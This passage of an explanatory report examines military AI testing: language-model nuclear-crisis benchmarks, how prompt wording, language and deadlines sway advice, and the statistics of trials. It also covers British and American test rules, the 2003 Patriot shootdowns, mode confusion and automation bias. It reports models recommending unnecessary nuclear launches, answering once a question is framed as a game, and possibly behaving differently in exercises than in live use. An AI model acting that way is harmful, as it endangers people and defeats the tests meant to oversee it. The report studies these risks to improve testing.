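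If the effect is real, it would matter in situations far less serious than nuclear war, because military orders often include deadlines. A staff officer who adds "we need an answer by six o'clock" to a request may change the advice the system gives as well as when it arrives.

### The same question, asked again or in other words

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used single questions instead of long games so that they could change one thing at a time. They wrote 151 scenarios and varied which real country was making the decision. In the escalation scenarios, they sometimes added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times.

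In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and the added sentences raised the rate for three. Some differences between countries may be strategically reasonable, but the researchers say they cannot judge this from their design.

No model recommended nuclear use itself in more than 1.9 per cent of its answers, which seems to contradict Payne's 95 per cent. Part of the gap may come from the length of his games, which averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision carried an independent 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, 45 per cent of such games would include it at least once. Decisions in a crisis are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but a low rate per answer may still add up to a substantial risk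 for a headquarters that asks for advice all day.

The models' answers also varied between attempts. All five answers to the same escalation prompt matched in only 43 per cent of cases. Even a model that gave its usual answer 85 per cent of the time would give five matching answers only about 44 per cent of the time. Still, a commander who asks once has no sign that another attempt might have produced a different answer. Some of the variation may come from the order of the options, which the researchers shuffled each time, and some from the randomness that language models normally use in choosing words. Engineers can reduce that randomness, but the answer might still change when somebody rephrases the question.

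*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) tested five models on free-form answers. All five were inconsistent, and their answers differed in far more than vocabulary or sentence structure. According to Jensen and colleagues, the study found that rewording a prompt, or running it again unchanged, changed the models' decisions. The answers varied less when the prompt described a specific incident than when it described a general crisis, probably because fewer responses made sense. Staff may therefore get more consistent advice by asking about a particular event.

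Translation is an even simpler change. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a fictional country in the last round of a board game. Their side had nuclear weapons, the opponent had none, and launching guaranteed victory. In one version the side was already certain to win, so a launch was unnecessary. The table gives the share of 30 attempts in which three of the models launched anyway:

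| Model | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |

If an alliance used Gemini Pro 3.1 in this way, a French officer and a Japanese officer could get opposite advice on the same question. Consistent advice is not necessarily restrained, because five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most attempts regardless of the language.

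Touchent also told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. Given an English prompt, the model launched in 37 per cent of attempts when told to reason in Japanese, 93 per cent when told to reason in English, and 40 per cent when given no such instruction. An office manager might add a line like "do all your analysis in English" to every prompt to keep records tidy, without realising that it could affect a decision about force.

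### Whether simulated crises exaggerate escalation

Critics reply that such results come more from the games than from the models. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, ran their own nuclear crisis game with AI players. When the players set their own goals and described their moves freely, they found ways to avoid war, even after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. But when the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

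League and Dawson ran only a few games and say they cannot tell whether their results differ from Payne's because of the goals or the free choice of moves. They propose running a few hundred games with one fixed model to find out. The earlier games support the suspicion that goals matter. In Payne's games, the side that escalated further gained territory, and Touchent's prompt included a statement that the model's leaders expected it to win, so a model that escalated in these games may have been playing well.

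*I'm Sorry, Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) puts more of the blame on the training texts. Published writing on nuclear strategy focuses on threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to deter enemies. Private discussions, in which officials express their doubts, seldom reach the training data. Panda and Reddie also argue that games between language models provide evidence about language models but very little about how people would behave in a crisis.

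These objections weaken the claim that language models are warlike by nature. They are less reassuring to anyone who plans to use a model as an adviser, because real headquarters also give their staff objectives. The people writing the prompts need to know if one sentence about the objective can move a model from compromise to nuclear strikes, whether the game or the training causes the change.

None of these experiments measures a system in service. A military version of a model may have extra training, secret data and different instructions, and officers will discuss its advice before acting. Jensen and colleagues say their multiple-choice format is not meant to reproduce how anyone uses these models. The nuclear-use rates from these experiments should therefore not be applied to a classified system. But the experiments show that ordinary changes in a request can alter a model's advice,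 so a military should vary the same things when it tests its own version.

### Exercises and live use

Most evidence about a military system comes from tests and exercises, which are useful only if the system behaves the same way in real operations. A trained model may not, because exercises contain clues that they are exercises. Targets appear on schedule, messages carry the word "exercise", and test ranges have familiar backgrounds. These clues can affect a model that has no concept of an exercise. For example, a recognition model whose training pictures all came from one range may simply work better there. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list gaps in performance between exercises and combat among the risks of military AI.

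A language model's answer can also depend on the stated purpose of a request. When Touchent asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, several models refused to answer, particularly Claude Sonnet. When he presented the same decision as a move in an academic game, all nine answered. A headquarters that rehearsed with such a model could get fluent advice in every exercise and a refusal in a real crisis. A model that was cautious in exercises and aggressive in live use would be more dangerous.

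Touchent's comparison is only indirect evidence, since he used it to design his experiment and did not report how often each model refused. None of the crisis studies compared a model's advice in an exercise with its advice in a real operation. A military could make this comparison with its own records by copying requests from a past operation, adding exercise markings to half of the copies, and checking whether the advice changes. This would measure the effect of the markings, but not of subtler clues such as the neatness of an invented scenario.

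### Detecting unfamiliar input, declining to answer and handing over

Designers can add software that compares a model's inputs with its training data and raises an alarm when the two differ. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, compared three such tools on aerial images. The tools differed in what they detected and how much computing time they needed, so better detection may mean a slower response, especially on a drone, which has little computing power to spare. Some methods also need a batch of images before they can detect a change, so a drone using batches of 50 may already have acted on 49 images before the alarm can sound.

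The alarm will make mistakes at any threshold, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs usually overlap. Suppose the battery's alarm catches 90 per cent of unfamiliar contacts and wrongly flags 5 per cent of familiar ones. In peacetime, 10 of every 1,000 contacts might be unfamiliar. The alarm would sound about 59 times, and about 50 of those alarms would be false. In wartime, if half of the contacts were unfamiliar, it would sound 475 times and miss 50 unfamiliar contacts. The crew would have eight times as many alarms to deal with when it could least spare the attention.

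After an alarm, the model can decline to give a label. A mine detector's screen must then distinguish "unable to tell" from "no mine found", or a person may walk into an area that the software could not assess. If the battery's model correctly declines to label a charter flight, the flight is protected under weapons tight but could be fired on under weapons free. Designers could reduce this danger by allowing automatic fire only at targets positively identified as hostile, whatever the weapons control status.

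Language models used as advisers need a different check. Staff could put each important question to the model several times, in different wordings and with the deadline removed, and show the commander how much the answers vary. If the answers conflict, the staff should disregard them and decide without the model. This requires little equipment but takes time, so staff will be tempted to ask only once in an urgent crisis.

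Handing a decision to a person works only if that person can be reached in time. The battery's crew sits beside the launchers, so the software can hand over to them even when it can't reach headquarters, although fifteen seconds may be too short for them to identify an unfamiliar contact. The valley drone has nobody nearby, so without a link it can only follow its fallback. An enemy who jams the link may also use smoke, so jamming and unfamiliar input are likely to occur together, and the drone will most often need help when its link is down.

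When an armed drone has lost its link to its operator and its alarm flags an unfamiliar contact, the safest rule is usually to break off the attack, even if the operator had approved the target. The rule will waste some missions, and an enemy may learn to trigger the alarm. The rule also does not help when the alarm misses an unfamiliar contact. The drone will then carry on with a wrong label and a high confidence score, and its operator will not find out until the link returns.

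## Testing a whole system across its conditions

A good score for a trained model covers only one part of a weapon. Whether the hypothetical battery launches also depends on its mode, its orders, its link and the people at the console. Parts that work well separately can also fail when combined, so testers have to run the whole system, including its crew, under as many conditions as time and money allow.

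### How many trials the battery would need

Take one of the battery's 2,880 configurations. Suppose the commander wants to be 95 per cent confident that the battery does the right thing at least 99 times in 100. If its true success rate were exactly 99 per cent, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure would be 0.99ⁿ. The testers need enough trials to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

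0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1, which means 299 trials.

A test plan that allows one failure needs 473 trials. One wrong decision in 100 is a lot for a missile battery, so the commander might ask for 99.9 per cent of decisions to be correct instead, which takes 2,995 trials without a failure.

Testing every configuration separately to the 99 per cent standard would take 2,880 × 299 = 861,120 trials. If each trial took ten minutes and testing ran day and night, this would take more than sixteen years. Testing the 60,480 transitions in which a single condition changes would take another 18 million trials.

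Testers could instead draw 299 trials at random from the mix of configurations they expect in service. If none failed, they could claim 99 per cent reliability on average across that mix, but the system might still fail every time in a rare configuration. If that configuration made up 1 in 200 of the expected cases, the 299 trials would have a 22 per cent chance of missing it entirely.

The calculation also assumes that trials are independent. Ten trials on one afternoon, with the same crew and weather, provide less information than ten on different days. The problem is worse for agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue a goal by choosing their own steps, sources and tools. Each step an agent takes affects the next, and an agent with a memory may behave differently by the end of the trials. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues,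 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies eight assumptions behind them, including that repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process. It concludes that agentic systems weaken all eight. The researchers reasoned from the properties of such systems and ran no trials, so they can't say by how much.

### Testing combinations

Combination testing reduces the number of tests by requiring only that every pair of values from two different conditions appear together in at least one test. Each test sets all five of the battery's conditions, so it covers ten pairs. The two longest lists in the battery's table, 8 environments and 6 system states, form 48 pairs. Each test can include only one of those 48, so covering every pair takes at least 48 tests. Covering every triple takes at least 8 × 6 × 5 = 240 tests, because the third-longest list has 5 values. Repeating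 each of 48 tests 299 times would take 14,352 trials, or about 100 days of continuous testing.

The method relies on most faults needing only one or two conditions. The Patriot failure at Dhahran needed two, but Friday's launch needed four at once: automatic fire with a damaged radar, weapons free, a lost link and civil aircraft nearby. In a set of 48 tests, four would combine automatic fire and a damaged radar with civil aircraft. If the other values were set at random, the chance that at least one of those four tests also had weapons free and a lost link would be only about one in four. With 240 tests covering every combination of three values, the chance would be about four in five.

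Even when a test covers the combination of conditions that triggers a fault, the system can pass by luck, because a configuration that fails one time in ten has a 90% chance of passing a single test. Combination tests also check the battery under fixed conditions, so they can miss a fault that appears only while a condition is changing.

Testers can also make the mistake of grouping unlike cases under one heading. In an invented example from Richard and colleagues, a planning agent proposes to move a maintenance unit between support areas and to move the unit screening the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who classes both as "unit reassignments" may test only the harmless one.

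### Choosing what to test most

Suppose the testers can run 3,000 trials. They could use 240 to cover every triple once and 2,392 to run eight dangerous cases 299 times each, though choosing those eight is the difficult part. That would leave 368 trials for following up anything odd.

| Situation | Harm if it goes wrong | How often by chance | Can an enemy cause it? | Extra trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
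| Peacetime, everything working, manual fire | Severe, but a person approves every shot | Very often | No | None |
| Automatic fire with a damaged radar, weapons free, airliners nearby | Severe | Rarely | Partly, by damaging the radar | 299 |
| Link fails while a shot is awaiting approval | Severe | Rarely | Yes, by jamming | 299 at each of several moments |
| Order to return to weapons tight arrives late | Severe for friendly aircraft | Sometimes | Yes, by jamming | 299 |
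| Out of missiles | None from a launch | Sometimes | Partly, by forcing the crew to use them up | None |

Testers can estimate the risk of an accident by multiplying its severity by its likelihood. That doesn't work for conditions an enemy can create, because peacetime records are little help in predicting how often they will occur. If jamming at a certain moment causes a wrongful launch or lets a missile through, testers should assume that somebody will eventually jam at that moment.

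Several of the eight places should go to cases where the link is lost during an engagement. On the battery's wartime setting, a lost link replaces approval with the fifteen-second countdown. If a request for approval is already on the screen when jamming cuts the link, it might lapse, stay open or turn into a countdown. Engineers who wrote the rules for each mode separately may never have decided which.

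Testers should cut the link at different points in the sequence, especially just before and just after an operator answers and in the last second of the countdown. Software engineers call testing at such edges boundary value analysis. Testers should also restore the link at those points, because a late approval could arrive after the crew has decided to hold fire.

### Simulators and field trials

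A simulator can run thousands of these cases overnight, including ones nobody could stage, such as an airliner full of passengers in front of a live battery. But it contains only what its programmers thought to put in. If they represented jamming as a clean break in the link, the simulator won't show what happens when the link cuts in and out or delivers half a message.

Field trials with real jamming include the actual radios, terrain and operators. But they are slow and expensive, and the jamming can disrupt civil aviation and telephones outside the range. A force may also be reluctant to show foreign observers how its weapons react. The Pentagon's independent operational test office, DOT&E, has reported gaps in the open-air ranges for testing long-range, networked attacks. Even a good range has only the testers' jammers, and the enemy's may behave differently.

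The best use of a small number of field trials may be to check the simulator. Suppose the simulator completes 10,000 runs without a failure, but the battery fails twice in 40 field trials of the same cases. The simulated runs suggest a failure rate below 0.03 per cent. At that rate, fewer than one in 10,000 sets of 40 trials would include two failures. The simulator is almost certainly leaving something out, and the testers should not rely on its results until they know what. Mixing real and simulated drones, as DARPA did in its CODE trials, makes large groups cheaper to test, but the simulated drones will still lack whatever the simulator leaves out.

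### Testing whether people can control the machine

Technical scores may not predict how well a system works in an operation, as CNAS (2025) points out in its advice on testing military AI. If the battery's model labels 97 per cent of aircraft correctly, testers still don't know whether the crew would stop a launch at one it mislabels. To find out, they have to run tests with trained operators at the console.

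The NATO group's draft requirements offer a starting point, and Boardman and McNeish expect many of the acceptance tests to involve users in a live or simulated setting. For the battery, a project might fill the blanks with measurable standards like these:

| Draft requirement | Possible standard | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| "Sufficiently accurate" understanding of the system's state | The operator names the mode, the link status and any radar fault in five seconds, 95 times in 100 | Blank the screen without warning and ask |
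| Ability to predict behaviour with "sufficient accuracy" | The operator correctly says what the software will do next, 90 times in 100 | Freeze the exercise, ask, then let it continue |
| "Sufficient time" to understand, decide and act | The operator stops a wrongful launch within fifteen seconds, 90 times in 100 | Show a charter flight that the software has labelled as a missile |
| "Sufficiently accurate" understanding of a future period without supervision | Headquarters lists every civil flight due in the next hour | Cut the link after the briefing and compare the list with what arrives |

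The first three standards together allow more failures than any one of them does alone. If an operator must name the mode, predict the launch and then stop it, and each percentage applies to those who passed the step before, only 77 per cent (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90) would succeed, and nearly a quarter of wrongful launches would go ahead.

Average reaction times can also mislead. Operators who take 11 seconds on average to stop a launch can still miss a 15-second limit. If their times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 seconds, about 16 per cent of them would be too late.

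The exercise must include real attacks as well as false ones, since a crew that pressed stop every time would otherwise pass. It must also surprise the crew, and after two charter flights with false labels, any crew will be looking for a third. Testers therefore learn more from many crews than from many trials with one. To be 95 per cent confident that at least 90 per cent of crews would stop the first wrongful launch they met, testers would need 29 new crews to all succeed, and a small army may not have that many.

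Richard and colleagues list effective human supervision among the eight assumptions but don't assess it, because doing so would require human-subject studies, which fall outside the practices they reviewed. They also note that operators can learn how much to rely on a system only if its performance has a known baseline. If the software keeps changing, an old test of the crew may be no better a guide to current human control than an old test of the machine.

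### What British rules require

JSP 936, a UK Ministry of Defence directive, requires much of this testing but gives few numbers, so each project has to decide how many trials are enough. Developers must demonstrate performance with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. On that principle, 29 trials without a failure might be enough for software that sorts supply requests, while 299 might be too few for a weapon that fires automatically.

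The directive's rule on context is stricter. For every agreed context of use, somebody must set out where people exercise control and who is accountable. If the context changes, they must examine both again. The battery's move from peace to war would clearly count as a change, but the directive sets no deadline for the new examination.

Developers must keep the data for final verification separate from the data used to build the model. If they test in a different environment from the one in which the system will operate, they must analyse the differences and deal with them. But the directive says only that they "should" provide evidence of how much of the operating envelope the tests covered, so this is recommended practice, not a duty. For a system with thousands of configurations, that is a serious weakness, because a developer could report excellent results without showing how many conditions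 it had tested.

After delivery, users must monitor both the AI system's performance and its surroundings. If the system behaves outside acceptable bounds, they must take it out of use until the right level of authority has reviewed it, though this is harder when the system is the only battery defending a port than when it is a planning tool.

The ministry calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the tools it depends on are still in development. Cockburn and Farrow (2026) examined the requirements one by one in *AI Assurance in UK Defence* and identified eight areas of difficulty. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* reports that these include managing evidence, judging whether it is adequate, and dealing with interaction between people and AI. Cockburn and Farrow consider the directive a sound foundation that still lacks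 methods, guidance and organisational capacity. They studied only its text, so their findings show where projects are likely to have trouble following it, but not how often they do.

### American guidance and a smaller test office

The Pentagon has issued several documents on testing AI since late 2024. DoD (2024) sets procedures for live-fire tests and for operational tests, in which troops use a weapon under realistic conditions. DoD's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends using the earlier tests, which help engineers improve a design, to examine teamwork between people and machines, unexpected behaviour and whether users trust the system too much or too little. DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers systems that run with little or no operator involvement.

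Much of this advice sits outside the main purchasing rules. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) used a hypothetical targeting programme to examine the Pentagon's process for buying software. It found that only the supplementary guidance explicitly covered AI testing, so a programme office that relied on the core rules alone could miss some of the guidance it needed.

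DOT&E, the office that oversees operational tests, has shrunk. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and end contractor support within seven days. His memo projected savings of $300 million a year. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that GAO later found the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight" and that some staff now oversaw programmes in areas of warfare where they lacked expertise.

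DOT&E's 2025 oversight list had 173 weapon programmes, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). That is almost six for each remaining civilian post. But in February 2026 the list included only 15 of the about 110 weapons on the Pentagon's fast-track route, although Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) says the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them.

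These cuts make it less likely that an independent expert will ask whether a test included a damaged radar, a jammed link and a tired crew. But the cuts affect all kinds of weapons, and the armed services still run their own tests, so they don't show that any particular AI system has gone untested.

### Retesting after an update

An update can make months of test evidence out of date. JSP 936 requires developers to test both new and existing behaviours after each update, partly because a retrained model can lose earlier abilities, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. Repeating old tests to check for such losses is called regression testing.

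Rerunning the 48 combination tests once would catch an update that broke something completely, but not one that made the battery slightly less reliable. Suppose an update lowers the battery's reliability from 99 to 97 per cent in every configuration. The new version would have a 77 per cent chance of failing at least one of the 48 tests, but the old version would have had a 38 per cent chance, so one failure would be weak evidence of a decline.

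Comparing the two versions on identical inputs reveals more. Testers could replay 10,000 recorded radar tracks through both and look only at the labels that changed. If the update corrected 50 wrong labels and made 10 correct ones wrong, the overall score would rise. But if those 10 were all charter flights, that would be a good reason to reject the update.

Full retesting can't keep up with frequent updates. The battery's 3,000 trials would take three weeks of continuous work, so a weekly update would arrive before testers had finished testing the last one. *White paper* (2026), which examines civilian research that armed forces could adopt, recommends tools that add to a dated record of evidence each time the software changes. Testers could then concentrate on what the update might have affected. Civilian users have validated such tools, but weapons are harder because a change to one part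 can alter how the crew responds to another. British purchasing doesn't make this easier, because the ministry still buys AI through a framework designed for physical equipment, according to CSIS.

Some systems also change without an update. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that tracks shipping and passes its picture from one watch to the next, with its own inferences mixed in with real observations. Its behaviour drifts as these accumulate, but its version number stays the same, so nothing triggers a retest. They suggest that evidence should have a named owner and a condition for when it expires. For the battery, test results might expire after 90 days, or sooner if the share of unfamiliar contacts doubles.

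### Whether war justifies thinner evidence

Testing takes time, and in a war people can die while they wait for a better system. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) argues that the United States must field AI faster than it has before to remain competitive. It aims to combine speed with rigour by tying each piece of evidence to an explicit claim. The late Patriot correction at Dhahran shows the harm delay can do, although the final delay there was in delivery, not testing.

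A rough calculation shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose new software for the battery would save one life every five days, and testing it would take three weeks. About four people would die because of the delay. Suppose also that the software may have a fault that testing would reveal and that would otherwise destroy an airliner carrying 150 people. If the chance of such a fault is 5 per cent, skipping the tests would lose 7.5 lives on average, so the commander should wait. At 2 per cent, the expected loss is three lives, and fielding the software at once looks better. The two options are equal at just under 3 per cent, but nobody is likely to know the chance that precisely before testing.

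The people who benefit from fielding software quickly may not be the people it puts at risk. Troops beside the battery might accept untested software to stop the next missile, but airline passengers who could be endangered by it have no say in that decision.

Commanders can grant partial permission. The battery could receive the new software after a short test but fire only manually, so that its crew could check each label while the longer trials continued. If manual fire is too slow against a salvo, the testers could start with 299 trials of automatic fire against fast, low missiles, which would take about two days. The battery could then fire automatically at those missiles only.

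## Keeping operators aware of the current mode

When a battery fires automatically at fast, low missiles and manually at everything else, its crew must always know which rule applies to the contact on the screen. Mode confusion occurs when an operator is mistaken about which mode a system is in.

### Mode confusion in airline cockpits

Much of the research on mode confusion is about airliners, whose computers can fly most of a route by themselves. Sarter and Woods argue in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* that the flexibility of such automation creates extra work for the person in charge, who has to choose a mode for each situation, know what every mode does and keep checking which one is active. Designers who add modes without supporting that work create new kinds of error.

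The typical error is an action that would be right in another mode. One Airbus type had a mode called "open descent", in which the engines went to idle and the aircraft descended regardless of its programmed altitude limits. One of the three ways pilots could enter it was to select a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude it was already heading for. A pilot apparently did this without realising it while approaching Bangalore in 1990, and the crew discovered the mode ten seconds before the aircraft hit the ground.

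Older automation changed mode only when someone commanded it to. Newer systems also change mode when they reach a preset target or when the software intervenes to prevent something unsafe, so an operator can be wrong about the mode without having touched anything.

Sarter and Woods tested 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 737 trainer. Fourteen had experience on the 737 and six were finishing their conversion to it. Each flew a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco while the researchers introduced failures and asked questions. Sixteen pilots described a way of abandoning a take-off at 40 knots that left the automatic throttle connected, and at that speed it would have pushed the power back up. Later, the guidance signal for the descent to the runway failed. The display showed this mainly by removing some symbols, and some pilots took several minutes to notice even though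 they were looking straight at the display.

The sample was small, the pilots were volunteers, and the equipment dates from around 1990. But most of the pilots used that equipment in their jobs, so inexperience explains little of the result.

Keeping track of the current mode quickly gets harder as modes are added. Four modes allow 12 different switches from one to another, and eight allow 56. The risk of missing a silent change also grows over a shift. If ten occur and an operator has a 95 per cent chance of noticing each one, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

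### The Tornado, March 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, U.S. Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot ran conventional software, not AI, but its failures have been examined more closely than those of most automated weapons.

Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who led the U.S. Army's research on Patriot crews after the shootings, describes the system's two modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode the system does not fire until an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers took the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, where friendly aircraft fly, and the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. The Army changed that instruction after the 1991 Gulf War because people are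 too slow to manage a ballistic missile interception step by step.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry into the first shooting. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. As it began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. The Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile heading straight for them. They sent an electronic identification challenge, got no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

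The board named eight contributory factors, five of them on the Patriot side. The computer's description of anti-radiation missiles covered those from all over the world, but the board thought it should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The self-defence rules did nothing to prevent a misclassified friendly aircraft from becoming a target. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they saw less of the airspace than they should have. They also lacked the unencrypted identification codes that all coalition aircraft were using. The board thought the poor communications may have made the codes harder to obtain.

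The Tornado's encrypted transponder, which should have answered the challenge, had a fault. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit might not have displayed. The aircrew had checked the switches, which were in the right positions. There was a procedure for aircraft with failed transponders, but the crew would have had to know about the failure to use it.

Both crews were wrong about the state of some equipment, and neither had a display that would have shown them the error. This was not strictly mode confusion, though, since nothing suggests that the Patriot crew was wrong about which mode its own system was in.

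Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The board says they had about a minute, and that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. The crew could have radioed the neighbouring battery within a minute, but would hardly have had time to look at the screen again in ten seconds.

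British and American investigators also assigned blame differently. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that U.S. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The British list of causes is more useful for preventing a repeat. A force that blames the transponder will repair transponders, but they will still fail occasionally, and the next aircraft to lose one will face the same broad missile description and the same rules.

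### The F/A-18, April 2003

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted targets checked again before any battery fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had them put their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April a Patriot unit's screens showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later traced the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the battalion's command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker, found no missile, and locked on to a U.S. Navy F/A-18 instead, whose pilot was killed.

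Unlike the Tornado case, this was mode confusion. In semi-automatic mode, a ready launcher fires only with permission. In automatic mode, with a target on the screen, it fires as soon as it is ready. The director either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. The precaution adopted after the Tornado made this mistake possible, because it turned a routine order about equipment into an order to fire without changing the order's wording.

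An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the director, concluding that he had enough evidence after the launch to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers that hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The director could have aborted the interceptor, but he would have had to realize within seconds that he had ordered a launch he never intended.

It is also unclear what the radar had detected. Central Command said, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, that the battery and then the command post mistook the jet itself for a missile. In Hawley's account, the missile track was false and the jet happened to be nearby. Better identification of aircraft might have prevented the shooting if Central Command's account is right, but it would not have removed the false track Hawley describes. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee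 that advises the Pentagon, warned that investigators often had too little data to establish exactly what failed.

Each of the four conditions played a part in the Tornado case, but in the F/A-18 case the machine's own state did most of the damage:

| Condition | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| System state | Broad missile description, missing codes in the battery, dead transponder in the aircraft | False track, automatic mode, launchers moved from standby to ready |
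| Posture | First days of a war, with crews expecting missiles and trained to fire early | The same, with extra caution after the Tornado |
| Rules of engagement | Self-defence allowed fire at whatever the system classed as an anti-radiation missile | Ballistic missiles were Patriot's assigned target, so the false track looked like a lawful one |
| Communications | Equipment missing, headquarters reachable only by relay | The order arrived, but its effect depended on a mode the sender had overlooked |

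### What changed after the shootings

After the second shooting, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, took away their authority to fire, even in self-defence. That protected friendly aircraft, but a battery often has too little time to ask permission before a ballistic missile lands. The units did not fire again in that war and, by luck, no more missiles came. The Air Force still held the authority to fire when Hawley wrote in 2017.

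The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's operating philosophy did not fit the war in Iraq. Crews had learned to trust largely automatic software, which would make sense in a heavy missile attack. But Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles in Iraq, during a campaign of some 41,000 coalition flights. If the software had mistaken just one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms in addition to the nine real ones, so almost a third of all alarms would have been false. In fact, two of the 11 engagements by U.S. units (18 per cent) hit friendly aircraft.

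The board asked for more operator control, better links between air-defence systems, and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended an identification check with a ground authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every way the transponder could fail.

The Army no longer thought two people in a van should run an engagement alone, so it revised Patriot's software and tried out a larger command post, the Fire Coordination Center. Hawley reports that when soldiers first tested the new arrangement, after months of training in 2005 and 2006, friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent". The units had held the scheduled training events but hadn't reached the intended standard, so the test doesn't show how well the command post would work with a properly trained crew.

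### Trust in machine advice

People often accept a machine's output without checking it against their own judgment, a tendency known as automation bias. It grows stronger under pressure and stress, according to research cited in Bode's *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025). The Army had encouraged this bias among Patriot crews. Hawley describes a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question", although operational tests had already shown that the software misclassified some tracks. Officers had also spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic had deteriorated, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

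Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied this tendency in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to identify aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little were the most likely to over-rely on it, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most.

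The participants were members of the public who faced no real missile, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a trained crew. The experiment also compared different people instead of following the same ones over time, so it doesn't show that teaching people about AI moves them along this curve. Still, an army that gives every operator a half-day introduction to AI should check whether that small amount of knowledge leads them to trust the machine too much.

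Telling crews to be sceptical doesn't solve the problem either. Say the invented battery's software labels 1,000 contacts and gets 50 wrong. A crew that never objects leaves all 50 errors in place. A crew that corrects 30 of them but also overrules 40 correct labels ends up with 60 errors. That crew may still be the better one if the 30 contacts it corrected were airliners and its 40 mistakes were harmless. An army has to record what kinds of label crews overrule and whether the crews were right, because the number of objections alone doesn't show whether supervision is helping.

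### When requests arrive faster than people can review them

An operator can have good judgment, know the mode and still lack the time to use either. Take one operator who supervises eight armed drones. Each drone sends a request to attack every 120 seconds, and each request takes 20 seconds to review properly. In every 120 seconds,

8 × 20 = 160 seconds of work arrive.

The operator falls 40 seconds behind in each cycle. After an hour, 240 requests have come in, the operator has reviewed 180, and 60 are waiting. A new request would wait 20 minutes, by which time the target may have moved or surrendered. To keep up, the operator has to cut each review from 20 seconds to 15 and never look away from the screen.

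Six drones would exactly fill the operator's time if their requests arrived evenly spaced. Real requests come in clusters. If they arrive at random, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before a review begins:

wait = load × 20 / (2 × (1 − load)),

where load is the share of the operator's time that the requests take up.

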